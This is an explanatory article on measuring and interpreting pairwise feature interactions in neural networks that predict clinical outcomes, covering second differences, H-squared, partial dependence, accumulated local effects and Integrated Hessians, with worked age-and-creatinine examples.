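# Detecting and plotting pairwise feature interactions in neural networks to explain clinical predictions

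## What an interaction in a trained model is

A clinical prediction network takes measurements on one patient and returns the probability of an outcome, such as death in hospital. Each measurement, such as age, a laboratory value or the presence of a diagnosis, is called a feature. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the features and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The results feed the next layer, and so on through the hidden layers. The last unit adds up its inputs, and a sigmoid function converts that sum into the predicted probability p, a number between 0 and 1. The sum itself is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Shao, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Clinical Data Analysis by Explaining Interaction Effects between Covariates*, trained a fairly typical network on data from 500,000 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. It has 29 features,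 eight hidden layers and a single output, the risk of Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within ten years.

Nobody can read the logic of such a network from its weights, so analysts usually score each feature for its contribution to the prediction. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) surveyed the most popular of these methods and found that all of them are limited to examining features one at a time. A doctor who learns that age and poor kidney function both raised a patient's predicted risk still cannot tell whether age would have mattered as much with healthy kidneys.

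Features with nearly equal importance scores can act differently in a prediction, and this is probably not rare. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) labelled each feature by how it acted, such as on its own, or amplified, switched off or reversed by other features. Oh then compared features with nearly equal scores from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among its features. Between 45 and 57% of these pairs had different labels. The data concerned insurance charges, wine, house prices and bicycle hire, so the percentage may be different for hospital records. The cause still applies to them, because a method that gives each feature a single score has to include any joint effect in the scores of the features that share it.

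### Main effects, interactions and the second difference

A main effect is the part of a model's output that depends on one feature alone. A pairwise interaction is the part that depends on two features jointly and cannot be written as a sum of their separate effects. Tsang and colleagues formally define a function f as having an interaction between features i and j when f cannot be written as the sum of two functions, one that ignores i and one that ignores j. The textbook example is a product term such as x₁x₂ in a regression, but sin(x₁ + x₂) also meets the definition.

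A feature can have a curved effect on the output without interacting with another feature. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with a small table. As one feature rises, the output runs 100, 90, 70 when the other feature is 0, and 120, 110, 90 when it is 1. The fall is uneven, but the second feature adds 20 everywhere, so the table is additive. If the last 90 were 130, the second feature would add 60 at that point and 20 elsewhere, which is an interaction.

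An invented example with two yes-or-no features will serve from here on. A network predicts death in hospital from, among other things, age over 75 and raised creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function. With everything else about the patient fixed, it gives these log-odds, with the probabilities in brackets:

| | Creatinine normal | Creatinine raised |
|---|---|---|
| Age 75 or under | −3.0 (0.047) | −2.2 (0.100) |
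| Age over 75 | −2.0 (0.119) | −0.5 (0.378) |

Take the patient with neither factor as the reference. Age over 75 adds 1.0 to the log-odds and raised creatinine adds 0.8, so a purely additive network would put the patient with both at −1.2. This network puts the patient at −0.5. The gap of 0.7 is the second difference:

f(both changed) − f(first changed) − f(second changed) + f(neither changed) = −0.5 + 2.0 + 2.2 − 3.0 = 0.7

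The interaction is 0.7 whichever feature we start with. Raised creatinine adds 0.8 to the log-odds of death in younger patients and 1.5 in older ones, while older age adds 1.0 with normal creatinine and 1.7 with raised creatinine. We therefore can't tell from the 0.7 which feature alters the effect of the other. Raised creatinine multiplies the odds of death by about 2.2 in younger patients and about 4.5 in older ones.

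A single-feature explanation that split the 0.7 equally between the two features would assign 1.35 to age and 1.15 to creatinine. A network with no interaction, in which age contributed 1.35 and creatinine 1.15, would get the same explanation.

### The output scale

On the probability scale, the second difference of the four cells is 0.378 − 0.119 − 0.100 + 0.047 = 0.206. If the last cell had the additive value, −1.2 in log-odds (a probability of 0.231), the interaction would be zero in log-odds but still 0.060 in probability.

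The sigmoid produces that remainder. A step of 0.8 in log-odds changes a probability more when the probability starts closer to 0.5. It raises the probability from 0.047 to 0.100 in the younger patients and from 0.119 to 0.231 in the older ones. *Non-significant p-values?* describes the same effect in ordinary logistic regression, where converting the output to probabilities introduces an interaction whether or not the analyst specified one. The sigmoid also affects single-feature scores. In the models that *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines, a feature's score for the log-odds depends only on that feature's value, while its score for the probability also depends on the other features.

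VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on some scale, so reporting that an interaction exists "on some scale" tells readers little more than that both factors matter.

Smoking, asbestos and lung cancer are the standard real example. Thompson and Zhao (2023), in *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity*, reconstructed the figures from a 1979 cohort study by Hammond and colleagues. VanderWeele and Knol use data that Hilt and colleagues published in 1986, and Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, use data from a 2002 study by Gustavsson and colleagues. The last two columns show what the value for people with both exposures would be if the separate effects added, and if they multiplied.

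| Data | Neither | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both | Both, if adding | Both, if multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, deaths per 100,000 | 11.3 | 54.6 | 121.0 | 601.9 | 164.3 | 585 |
| Hilt, cases per 100,000 | 110 | 670 | 950 | 4,500 | 1,510 | 5,786 |
| Gustavsson, relative risk | 1.0 | 10.2 | 21.7 | 43.1 | 30.9 | 221.3 |

In the Hammond data, the two exposures together bring 437.6 more deaths per 100,000 than the sum of their separate effects, but Thompson and Zhao found no interaction when they fitted a logistic regression to the same data (P = 0.958). In the Hilt data, the second difference is positive in risk (+0.0299) but negative in log-odds (about −0.22). In the Gustavsson data, the joint effect is far below the product of the separate effects, and it exceeds their sum by an amount that is not statistically significant.

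Larger analyses found similar results. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (2015), a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found that the joint risk was somewhat more than additive and possibly less than multiplicative. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis* (2017) also reports a more than additive risk for men, with no departure from a multiplicative relationship. A network that had learned this relationship perfectly could therefore show an interaction of zero or slightly below zero in log-odds, even though this is one of the best-known interactions in medicine.

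The right scale depends on the purpose, and log-odds are better for finding out what a network has learned. The last unit adds its inputs on that scale, so a non-zero second difference comes from the hidden layers, not the sigmoid. Shao and colleagues give another reason to use log-odds. When the model is a logistic regression, the second difference in log-odds, divided by the changes in the two features, equals the coefficient of the product term. Clinicians and statisticians already know how to interpret that coefficient.

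Probabilities are the better choice for deciding what to do for patients, because the benefit is measured in deaths avoided. VanderWeele and Knol use the Hilt data to show that clearing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, because asbestos adds 3.55 percentage points of risk for smokers and 0.56 for non-smokers. Relative risks might suggest starting with non-smokers' homes, because asbestos multiplies the risk of non-smokers by 6.1 and that of smokers by only 4.7. Thompson and Zhao trace a consensus for using absolute risks in clinical decisions to STROBE, a 2007 statement on how to report observational studies. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) ties the argument to decisions whose consequences correspond to the number of cases caused or prevented.

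VanderWeele and Knol recommend almost always reporting interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales, but few studies do. They cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% examined interaction in some form and only one gave a measure on the additive scale.

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. No transformation can do that when an effect reverses direction. Their example is a type of hormone replacement therapy and cancer of the womb lining. Among women of normal weight, those who had used the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of those who had not. Among obese women, those who had used it had 0.67 times the risk. The four-cell example has no such reversal, since each factor raises the risk whether or not the other is present.

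### The network, the data and correlated inputs

The 0.7 describes the network, which may have learned an interaction that is absent from the pattern of deaths in the hospital or missed one that is present.

A network can predict well and still fail to learn an interaction that is present in the data. Shao and colleagues simulated 50,000 cases with 100 features and 20 true product terms, then trained a ten-layer network on them. The network had an AUC of 0.950 (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). But the measured interactions for the ten product terms of medium strength were close to zero, no different from those of pairs with no interaction. No method can extract an interaction that the network did not learn.

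A trained model can also contain interactions that the data-generating process lacks. Oh applied one measure first to an additive function and then to models fitted to noisy samples from it. The largest interaction was exactly zero in the function itself, 0.023 standard deviations of the output in a fitted neural network, and 0.069 in a random forest. These interactions are small, but Gao and Sun expect some interaction between nearly every pair of features in any fitted model, because models also fit noise. Analysts therefore need a rule for deciding which pairs to keep.

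Correlation between the inputs is also different from an interaction, though people often confuse the two. Kidney function tends to decline with age, so raised creatinine is more common among patients over 75. This correlation depends on how many patients fall into each of the four cells, whereas the interaction depends only on the four log-odds. If a hospital admitted twice as many older patients with raised creatinine, the correlation would change, but the interaction in the same network would still be 0.7.

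Interaction and dependence are easily confused because both make two features together worth more or less than the sum of what each is worth alone. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) uses house prices to separate them. Longitude is little help in predicting a price without latitude, and the two interact because only together do they fix the location. Closeness to the ocean is useful alone, but it is dependent on the two coordinates, which can replace it.

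They also construct a case in which the effects of correlation and the product term cancel. Two features with a correlation of 0.5 and a strong product term each explain half of the variance alone and all of it together, as do two independent features with no product term. Comparing accuracy with and without each feature is therefore not enough to distinguish these cases. The term "interaction" is also ambiguous, since *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses it for both effects and distinguishes synergistic interactions from redundant ones.

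Correlated features can also lead a model to learn an interaction between the wrong pair. Gao and Sun simulated a true interaction between two features and added a noisy copy of each, with a correlation of 0.9, to act as a proxy. In 19 of 20 runs, boosted decision trees picked up the true pair and two proxy pairs, whose interactions were about a seventh as strong. Neural networks picked up only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. Hospital data contain many near-copies, such as urea and creatinine. Correlated inputs also make interactions harder to measure, because replacing one value while keeping the other can produce a patient who could not exist.

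### One patient and the average patient

With a product term, every patient has the same interaction per unit of change in the two features. In a neural network, the interaction can vary between patients. In a second simulation, Shao and colleagues included one product term with a coefficient of 5 and one pair of features that combined through an exponential and a sine. For the product term, the interaction score was 5.0 for all four randomly chosen individuals. For the other pair, their scores were 4.54, 7.88, 12.28 and 8.86, and the population average of 7.24 does not describe any of them especially well.

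Averages can be even more misleading when the effects being averaged have opposite signs. In a model of medical insurance charges, Oh found that the interaction part of smoking's effect changes sign at a body-mass index of 30, so averaging it over smokers above and below 30 would cancel much of it.

A patient's interaction also depends on the reference value. If the reference is the patient with neither factor, the second difference for a 60-year-old with raised creatinine is zero, because only one feature differs from the reference. The network still contains the 0.7 interaction, but it does not affect that prediction.

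Different kinds of interaction can also produce the same second difference. Oh compares two rules over two features, each high half the time. The first rule raises an alarm if either feature is high, and the second only if both are. The second difference is −0.25 for a patient with both features high under the first rule, and also for a patient with only one high under the second. In the first patient each feature makes the other unnecessary, while in the second the low feature prevents the high one from raising an alarm.

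An analyst can measure interactions from the network's predictions, from its gradients and weights, or by dividing one patient's prediction among pairs of features. Another option is to fit a model whose pair terms are directly visible. The analyst then decides which pairs to keep, plots them, and reads the plots for what the model has learned. It makes sense only after these steps to ask whether a pattern reflects effect modification, in which the causal effect of one variable differs across levels of another, and how to present it to clinicians.

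## Measuring interactions from the model's predictions

Calculating the 0.7 in the age and creatinine example required four predictions and some subtraction, but not the network's weights. An analyst can do the same with any model that returns a prediction by changing some of a patient's features, rerunning the model and comparing the outputs.

### An interaction score for each patient

Shao and colleagues start by choosing a reference value for every feature. Take a patient with values x₁ and x₂ on two features whose reference values are r₁ and r₂. The patient's interaction score is

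[f(x₁, x₂) − f(r₁, x₂) − f(x₁, r₂) + f(r₁, r₂)] / [(x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂)]

where f is the predicted log-odds and all the other features keep the patient's own values. The numerator is the second difference, and the denominator converts it into a rate per unit of each feature. A patient who has the reference value on either feature gets no score, because the denominator would be zero. The population score is the mean over everyone else.

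In a logistic regression with a product term, the log-odds are a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂. Substituting this expression into the numerator cancels the terms in a, b and c and leaves d(x₁x₂ − r₁x₂ − x₁r₂ + r₁r₂) = d(x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂). Dividing by the denominator gives d, the product coefficient, for every patient and every choice of reference.

In the four-cell example, both features take the value 0 or 1 and the reference is 0, so the denominator is 1 and the score for an older patient with raised creatinine is the second difference, 0.7. With continuous features, the score depends on the units. If an analyst rescales age from years to a 0–1 range that covers 50 years, every score involving age becomes 50 times larger, so it makes sense to put the features on similar scales before comparing the scores of different pairs.

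Shao and colleagues tested the score in the two simulations mentioned earlier. In the first, half of the 100 features were yes-or-no and half were continuous. The true log-odds contained the 20 product terms, with coefficients between −10 and 10, as well as 100 linear terms and 20 squared terms, with coefficients between −1 and 1. They trained the network on 60% of the 50,000 cases and calculated the population scores from it. For the 20 true pairs, every score had the right sign, and the rank correlation between the scores and the true coefficients was 0.979.

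This overstates how well the score would work for someone who did not already know which pairs interact, because the correlation covers only the 20 true pairs. An analyst would face all 4,950 pairs of the 100 features and could not have picked out the ten medium-strength pairs by the size of their scores, which were near zero. The network had probably learned those ten interactions weakly, since their scores still had the right signs and roughly the right order.

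In the second simulation, Shao and colleagues applied the score directly to a formula, so errors in training a network could not affect the result. The formula gives the log-odds from four features, each between −1 and 1:

−2 + sin(πx₁) + cos(πx₂) + exp(x₃) + log(x₄ + 1.5) + 5x₁x₂ + 5 exp(x₂) sin(πx₃/2) − 10x₃x₄

The score recovered both product coefficients exactly and was zero for the three pairs that do not interact, even though all four features have curved effects of their own. The score for the pair x₂ and x₃ differed between individuals mostly because the exponential is steeper at high values of x₂. It was 4.54 for the individual with an x₂ of −0.82 and 12.28 for the one with an x₂ of 0.94. Neither simulation included correlations between the features, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge are common in real data.

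### The partial dependence surface and its residual table

A single score cannot show where in the range of two features an interaction occurs. A partial dependence surface can, and Gao and Sun build one as follows:

1. Choose a grid of values for each feature, such as quantiles for a laboratory value or every level of a category.
2. Take a sample of real patients, called the background data. Set the two features to one pair of grid values in all of them, leave everything else as it is, and average the predictions.
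3. Repeat this for every pair of grid values. The averages form a table, which is the partial dependence surface.
4. From each cell, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the overall mean. The result is the residual table.

Suppose the averages over the background patients equal the four log-odds in the example. With equal weight on every cell, the surface and its means are:

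| | Creatinine normal | Creatinine raised | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 75 or under | −3.0 | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| Age over 75 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Column mean | −2.5 | −1.35 | −1.925 |

For older patients with raised creatinine, the residual is −0.5 + 1.25 + 1.35 − 1.925 = 0.175. It is also 0.175 for patients with neither factor, and −0.175 for patients with only one. If the surface were additive, every residual would be zero, even if the separate effects were curved.

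The residuals are a quarter of the size of the second difference because the row and column means already contain part of the interaction. Going from the younger row to the older one adds 1.0 with normal creatinine and 1.7 with raised creatinine, an average of 1.35. A residual of +0.175 for patients with neither factor therefore means that the best additive table would put them 0.175 too low, not that the interaction raises their risk. The second difference of the residual table is still 0.7.

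### Friedman's H-squared

With dozens of features, an analyst needs one number per pair to decide which tables to look at. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a statistic that is now widely known as Friedman's H-squared:

H² = Σ [F₁₂(x₁, x₂) − F₁(x₁) − F₂(x₂)]² / Σ F₁₂(x₁, x₂)²

F₁₂ is the partial dependence surface, and F₁ and F₂ are the partial dependence curves of the two features alone. All three are centred to have a mean of zero. The sums run over the patients in the data. The result is the share of the surface's variation that is not explained by the two curves.

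In the example, with equal weights on the four cells, the mean squared residual is 0.175², or 0.0306. The variance of the whole surface is 0.8169. H² is therefore about 0.037, so the interaction accounts for 3.7% of the variation in the surface.

Friedman and Popescu defined a similar statistic for the total interaction of one feature with all the others. Alkhamis, Al Jarallah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting in-hospital and 30 days adverse events*, used both statistics on models of 1,976 heart patients in Kuwait. In a random forest that predicted complications in hospital, ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, had the largest total interaction. The diuretic furosemide was one of the two features that interacted with it most strongly. The statistic's numerator and denominator both come from the model's predictions, so it doesn't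 measure how much of the variation in patients' outcomes the interaction explains, although they describe it as the proportion of variance in the data that the interaction explains.

A more serious problem is that the denominator includes the main effects. If older age added 4.0 instead of 1.0 to the log-odds with normal creatinine, H² would fall from 0.037 to 0.006, even though the interaction would still be 0.7. Clinical models contain many features with strong main effects, and these may be the features whose interactions matter most.

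The opposite error also occurs. Gao and Sun give an example with features that are equally likely to be −1 or 1. The true function is 10x₁ + x₁x₂, and the fitted model adds a small multiple of x₃x₄ as an error. The true pair has an H² of only 1/101 because the main effect of x₁ dominates its surface. The false pair has an H² of 1, the maximum in this setting, however small the error is, because its surface contains nothing else. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, found a similar problem with boosted trees on simulated data. H² missed the true interaction, and the two pairs it ranked highest consisted entirely of features absent from the true function.

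Dropping the denominator solves this problem, and in Gao and Sun's tests it nearly doubled the share of true pairs among the 15 ranked highest. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, suggests taking the square root of the numerator, which keeps the measure in the units of the prediction. In the example, this gives 0.175 log-odds when averaged over the four cells. Friedman and Popescu suggested dividing by the variance of all the model's predictions for analysts who want only the influential interactions. That denominator is the same for every pair, so it doesn't change their order.

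Greenwell and colleagues proposed a different measure, based on how much the importance of one feature varies when the other is held at different values. It cannot be negative, so it does not show whether two features strengthen or weaken each other's effects. In the second simulation by Shao and colleagues, the measure was 1.53 for the pair with coefficient 5 and 4.93 for the pair with coefficient −10.

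### Reference values and background patients

Shao and colleagues recommend using common values as references, such as the mean or median of a measurement, or the absence of a diagnosis. The choice of reference doesn't affect the score of a product term, but it can greatly change the scores of other interactions. The individual in the second simulation scored 12.28 with a reference of 0 for both features. With a reference of −1, the same formula gives that person a score of about 4.0. Both scores are correct, but they are based on different comparisons, so reports of these scores should always state the reference values.

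The background data affect partial dependence in much the same way, even though it has no reference patient. Suppose the interaction between age and creatinine were +0.7 in women and −0.7 in men. If half the background patients were women, the surface would be additive. If 80% were women, its second difference would be 0.42. Gao and Sun note this limitation in their own method, where a product of three features can vanish from the average surface even though it is present for every patient. One safeguard is to calculate the table for individual patients, or for separate groups, before averaging.

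The result also depends on how common each value is, because analysts often weight the grid by frequency. With equal weights, the mean squared residual in the example is 0.0306. If only 5% of patients were over 75 and 5% had raised creatinine, weighting by these frequencies would reduce it to 0.0011, although the network and its second difference of 0.7 would be unchanged. The residual would be 0.63 for patients with both factors and almost zero for those with neither. A frequency-weighted summary can therefore rank a large interaction low if it affects a rare group of patients, which may be the wrong order for a clinician who treats that group.

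### Correlated features and impossible patients

The calculations so far have replaced one feature without regard to the others, which can produce combinations of values that no real patient has. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status among the patients means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

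Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. Some combinations of feature values are impossible, such as a 6-year-old who is 193 cm tall. Others are plausible but absent from the training data, so a flexible model has had nothing to learn from there. Grömping considers the second problem more important. It is also harder to notice, because a doctor would see nothing wrong with the combination.

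A network can predict very well overall and still give meaningless predictions for such patients. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) simulated two features that were almost equal in every case, with an outcome of x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and trained 50 small neural networks, each on a new sample of 200 cases. Their cross-validated accuracy was close to the theoretical limit. Yet on many of the samples, the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, because much of each average came from feature combinations absent from the network's training data.

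Extrapolation can also produce interactions that don't exist in the outcome. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on an outcome that depended only on x₁, and included a second feature, x₂, that had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The predictions depended almost entirely on x₁ where there were data, but outside that region they also changed with x₂. Because the effect of x₂ differs between the two regions, the predictions are not additive, and a partial dependence surface that covers both regions would contain an interaction.

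Even a model's predictions for real patients may not be enough to determine which features interact. Friedman and Popescu point out that a model can represent the curved effect of one feature by combining that feature with a highly correlated one. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in every patient, then so are x₁² and x₁x₂, and two networks could make nearly the same predictions for everyone in a hospital even though only one contains an interaction.

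An alternative is to replace features conditionally, so that each artificial patient resembles a real one. For a pair such as age and creatinine, this means filling in the other features only from patients with similar age and creatinine. However, the surface can then include the effects of those other features. Suppose a purely additive network adds 1.0 to the log-odds for frailty, and that 10% of patients with neither old age nor high creatinine are frail, as are 20% of those with one and 60% of those with both. The conditional averages then include an interaction of 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 between age and creatinine, although the network has none and independent replacement would give zero.

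Neither approach is therefore always right. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that, for single-feature importance scores, the two approaches often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings. Independent replacement is suited to studying what a network computes, provided that its predictions are meaningful for inputs outside the data. Conditional replacement describes how predictions differ between the kinds of patients who actually exist, but some of those differences come from features outside the pair.

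Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional replacement, retraining the model without the feature, or fitting a simpler model to its predictions. Retraining is a good way to find out whether the data contain an interaction, but the new model may differ from the one the hospital uses.

Another option is to keep the original predictions and change how the analyst separates main effects from interactions. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, work with a rule that takes the correlations into account. The pair term has to average zero in every row and column when each cell counts in proportion to its actual number of patients. Suppose a third of patients are over 75, and 40% of them have raised creatinine, compared with 10% of the younger patients. The residuals under this rule are:

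| | Creatinine normal | Creatinine raised |
|---|---|---|
| Age 75 or under | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| Age over 75 | −0.12 | 0.18 |

The largest residual is now in the rarest cell, but the second difference is still 0.7. The correlation changes how the table divides the interaction among the four groups, but not its strength. The theory of Ferrere and colleagues for continuous features also assumes that every combination of values has some minimum probability, so it does not cover data in which some combinations cannot occur.

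### Accumulated local effects

Apley's method, accumulated local effects (ALE), handles missing combinations of feature values by making only small changes to each patient's values. The analyst divides the range of two features into a grid of small cells. For each patient, the analyst calculates the second difference of the model's predictions at the four corners of the patient's cell, keeping the other features unchanged. The analyst then averages these differences within each cell, adds up the averages starting from the lowest values of both features, and subtracts the main effects. For a patient with high creatinine and high urea, the analyst changes each value only slightly, so the model does not have to predict for someone with high creatinine and very low urea.

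This also prevents the leak from frailty, because each second difference compares four predictions with the same frailty status. In an additive network, the second difference is therefore zero for every patient. In the simulation with 50 neural networks, the ALE curves for single features were close to the true effects in every run. The simulation did not test pairs, so it is weaker evidence for them.

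ALE and partial dependence can give very different pictures of the same interaction. Apley works through the function x₁x₂, where both features have a standard normal distribution and a correlation of ρ. The pair terms are:

- Partial dependence: x₁x₂
- ALE: x₁x₂ − ρ(x₁² + x₂² − 1)

The extra part of the ALE term is a sum of single-feature functions, so it changes the plotted values but not any second difference. With a correlation of 0.9, at the point where both features equal 2, the partial dependence term is 4 and the ALE term is −2.3. It would be wrong to read the ALE value as "these two high values together lower the prediction." The remaining difference appears in the main effects, which are zero under partial dependence and curved under ALE.

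Researchers disagree about whether that curve is desirable. Grömping studied a regression with a product term in which the average slope for one feature is 0.5. The partial dependence slope is 0.5 whatever the correlation between the two features. With a correlation of −0.9, the ALE slope falls from 0.86 to 0.14 as that feature rises from 40 to 60, and with a correlation of 0.9 it rises from 0.14 to 0.86. ALE curves for the same model would therefore show different main effects in two hospitals with different patients. Apley considers the question largely academic, because nobody should interpret main effects on their own when there is a strong interaction. For correlated features, Grömping suggests calculating separate partial dependence curves for groups of patients with similar values of the second feature.

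ALE has practical limits too. It averages over the patients in each cell, so it can't produce an estimate for a cell without patients. Categories need an order, as Grömping notes, because the method adds up changes from one value to the next. For yes-or-no features such as pregnancy, the only possible step is from absent to present, so using small cells doesn't prevent the method from creating impossible patients.

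### The cost in model calls

A model with p features has p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the work. The table gives the number of predictions for n patients and the total for all 1,225 pairs of 50 features with 10,000 patients.

| Method | Predictions per pair | All pairs, 50 features, 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction score | 4n | 49 million |
| ALE, any grid | 4n | 49 million |
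| Partial dependence, 12 × 12 grid | 144n | 1.8 billion |
| H² at each patient's own values | up to 2n² | 245 billion |

The interaction score can require even fewer predictions, because many of them are used for more than one pair. Each patient needs one prediction with the original values, one with each feature at its reference, and one with each pair at its reference. For 50 features, that makes 1,276 predictions per patient, or about 13 million in total. The number of predictions ALE needs does not depend on the grid size, whereas partial dependence needs more with every grid point. Apley calculates that partial dependence needs 625 times as many predictions as ALE on a 50 × 50 grid.

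These numbers are manageable for a network that uses tabular patient data. Gao and Sun made about 1.7 billion predictions for 1,225 pairs in roughly four minutes on one graphics processor, including training two models. At that speed, the full H² calculation in the table would take almost ten hours. Analysts can shorten it by using a sample of patients or calculating H² on a grid. *Feature Interaction* warns that sampling makes the statistic unstable and recommends repeating the calculation a few times to check that the result is stable.

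## Measuring interactions from a neural network's gradients and weights

The methods so far work on any model because they need only its predictions. An analyst with access to the network can also use its gradients and weights. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes, and the software that trains neural networks already calculates it.

### The mixed second derivative

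The mixed second derivative of the log-odds with respect to age and creatinine, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, measures how quickly the slope for age changes as creatinine changes. The interaction score of Shao and colleagues approaches this derivative as the reference values approach the patient's own. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives for all pairs of features. Its diagonal entries measure the curvature of single features, and its off-diagonal entries measure interactions.

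The four log-odds in the example fit a smooth formula, where a is 1 for age over 75 and c is 1 for raised creatinine:

f = −3.0 + 1.0a + 0.8c + 0.7ac

The slope for age is 1.0 + 0.7c, so the mixed derivative is 0.7 everywhere.

In many real networks, however, this derivative is zero almost everywhere. A popular type of hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is a patchwork of regions, and within each region it is exactly linear. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, point out that its Hessian is therefore zero almost everywhere. For example, a ReLU network could make the same four predictions with this formula:

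f = −3.0 + 1.0a + 0.8c + 0.7 max(0, a + c − 1)

The second difference is still 0.7, but the mixed derivative is zero on both sides of the line a + c = 1 and undefined on it, because the interaction comes entirely from the fold between two flat regions.

Switching to probabilities doesn't help, because the sigmoid makes the mixed derivative non-zero for almost any two features that affect the prediction, even in an additive network.

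Smooth networks have a different problem, saturation. If the output has levelled off near a patient's feature values, every derivative there is close to zero, even if the two features interacted strongly to bring the output to that level.

### Integrated Hessians

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) introduces Integrated Hessians, which addresses saturation by averaging second derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the patient's feature values. The method comes from applying the older Integrated Gradients method to itself.

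Integrated Gradients divides one prediction among single features. The analyst chooses a reference x′, moves in a straight line from it to the patient x, and averages the slope for feature i along the way. Multiplying this average by the change in the feature gives its contribution:

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The contributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′). Since each contribution is itself a function of the patient's values, the analyst can use the same formula to find how much of age's contribution comes from creatinine. This takes two steps:

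1. Differentiate φᵢ with respect to xⱼ. A change in xⱼ moves a point on the path by only α times as much, which puts a factor of α inside the integral, next to the mixed derivative.
2. Average the result along the path again, with β as the position, and multiply by xⱼ − x′ⱼ. At position β, feature i has covered only β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) of its distance, which adds a factor of β.

For two different features, this gives:

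Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Each feature also has a self term, Γᵢᵢ, which is φᵢ minus the feature's entries with all other features. All entries in the table add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integrals with a sum over points on the path, and completeness can be used to check whether there are enough points. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were always enough and about 50 often were.

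In the example, take the patient with both factors and use the patient with neither as the reference. In the smooth formula the mixed derivative is always 0.7, and the average of αβ is a quarter, so each off-diagonal entry is 0.175:

| | Age | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.175 | 0.175 |
| Creatinine | 0.175 | 0.975 |

The four entries add up to 2.5, the difference between −0.5 and −3.0. The rows add up to 1.35 and 1.15, the same contributions that a single-feature explanation gives when it splits the interaction equally.

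The pair's two entries add up to only 0.35, half of the interaction. The other half is in the self terms, each of which is 0.175 larger than the feature's effect when the other is normal. Janizek and colleagues interpret the self term as a main effect, but a clinician who read 1.175 as the effect of age alone would overestimate it. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue that if a function contains only an interaction between two features, a method should assign all of it to that pair, which Integrated Hessians does not do. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's version of the formula also combines the two off-diagonal entries, so it would give 0.35 for this patient, and reports need to state which version they use.

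Janizek and colleagues used the XOR function to show what the path adds. XOR is high when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present, and low when both or neither are. They trained a network to reproduce it and explained the case with both features present, using the case with neither as the reference. Integrated Gradients gave each feature a contribution of zero, because the slope for each feature is positive early on the path and negative later, and the two cancel. The explanation was therefore the same as the one for the reference.

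Integrated Hessians gave self terms of +5.48 and off-diagonal entries of −5.48. These also add up to zero, but they show that each feature alone would raise the output and that the effects cancel when both are present. The Hessian at the data points could not have shown this, because the network's output was flat at all four combinations and every second derivative there was zero. Integrated Hessians could because its path crosses the slopes between those points.

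### Replacing ReLU with a smooth function

Averaging along a path does not solve the ReLU problem, because the average of zeros is zero. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace every ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

SoftPlus(z) = log(1 + e^(kz))/k

The curve gets closer to ReLU as k increases. The weights stay the same, so the network doesn't need retraining, and the hospital can keep using the original network for predictions.

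The smoothed network is still a slightly different model. In the ReLU version of the example, a k of 10 reduces the second difference from 0.70 to 0.60, and a k of 1 reduces it to 0.17. It is therefore sensible to compare the predictions, and a few second differences, before and after the replacement. Smoother networks need fewer points on the path. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of points that grows with the square of k.

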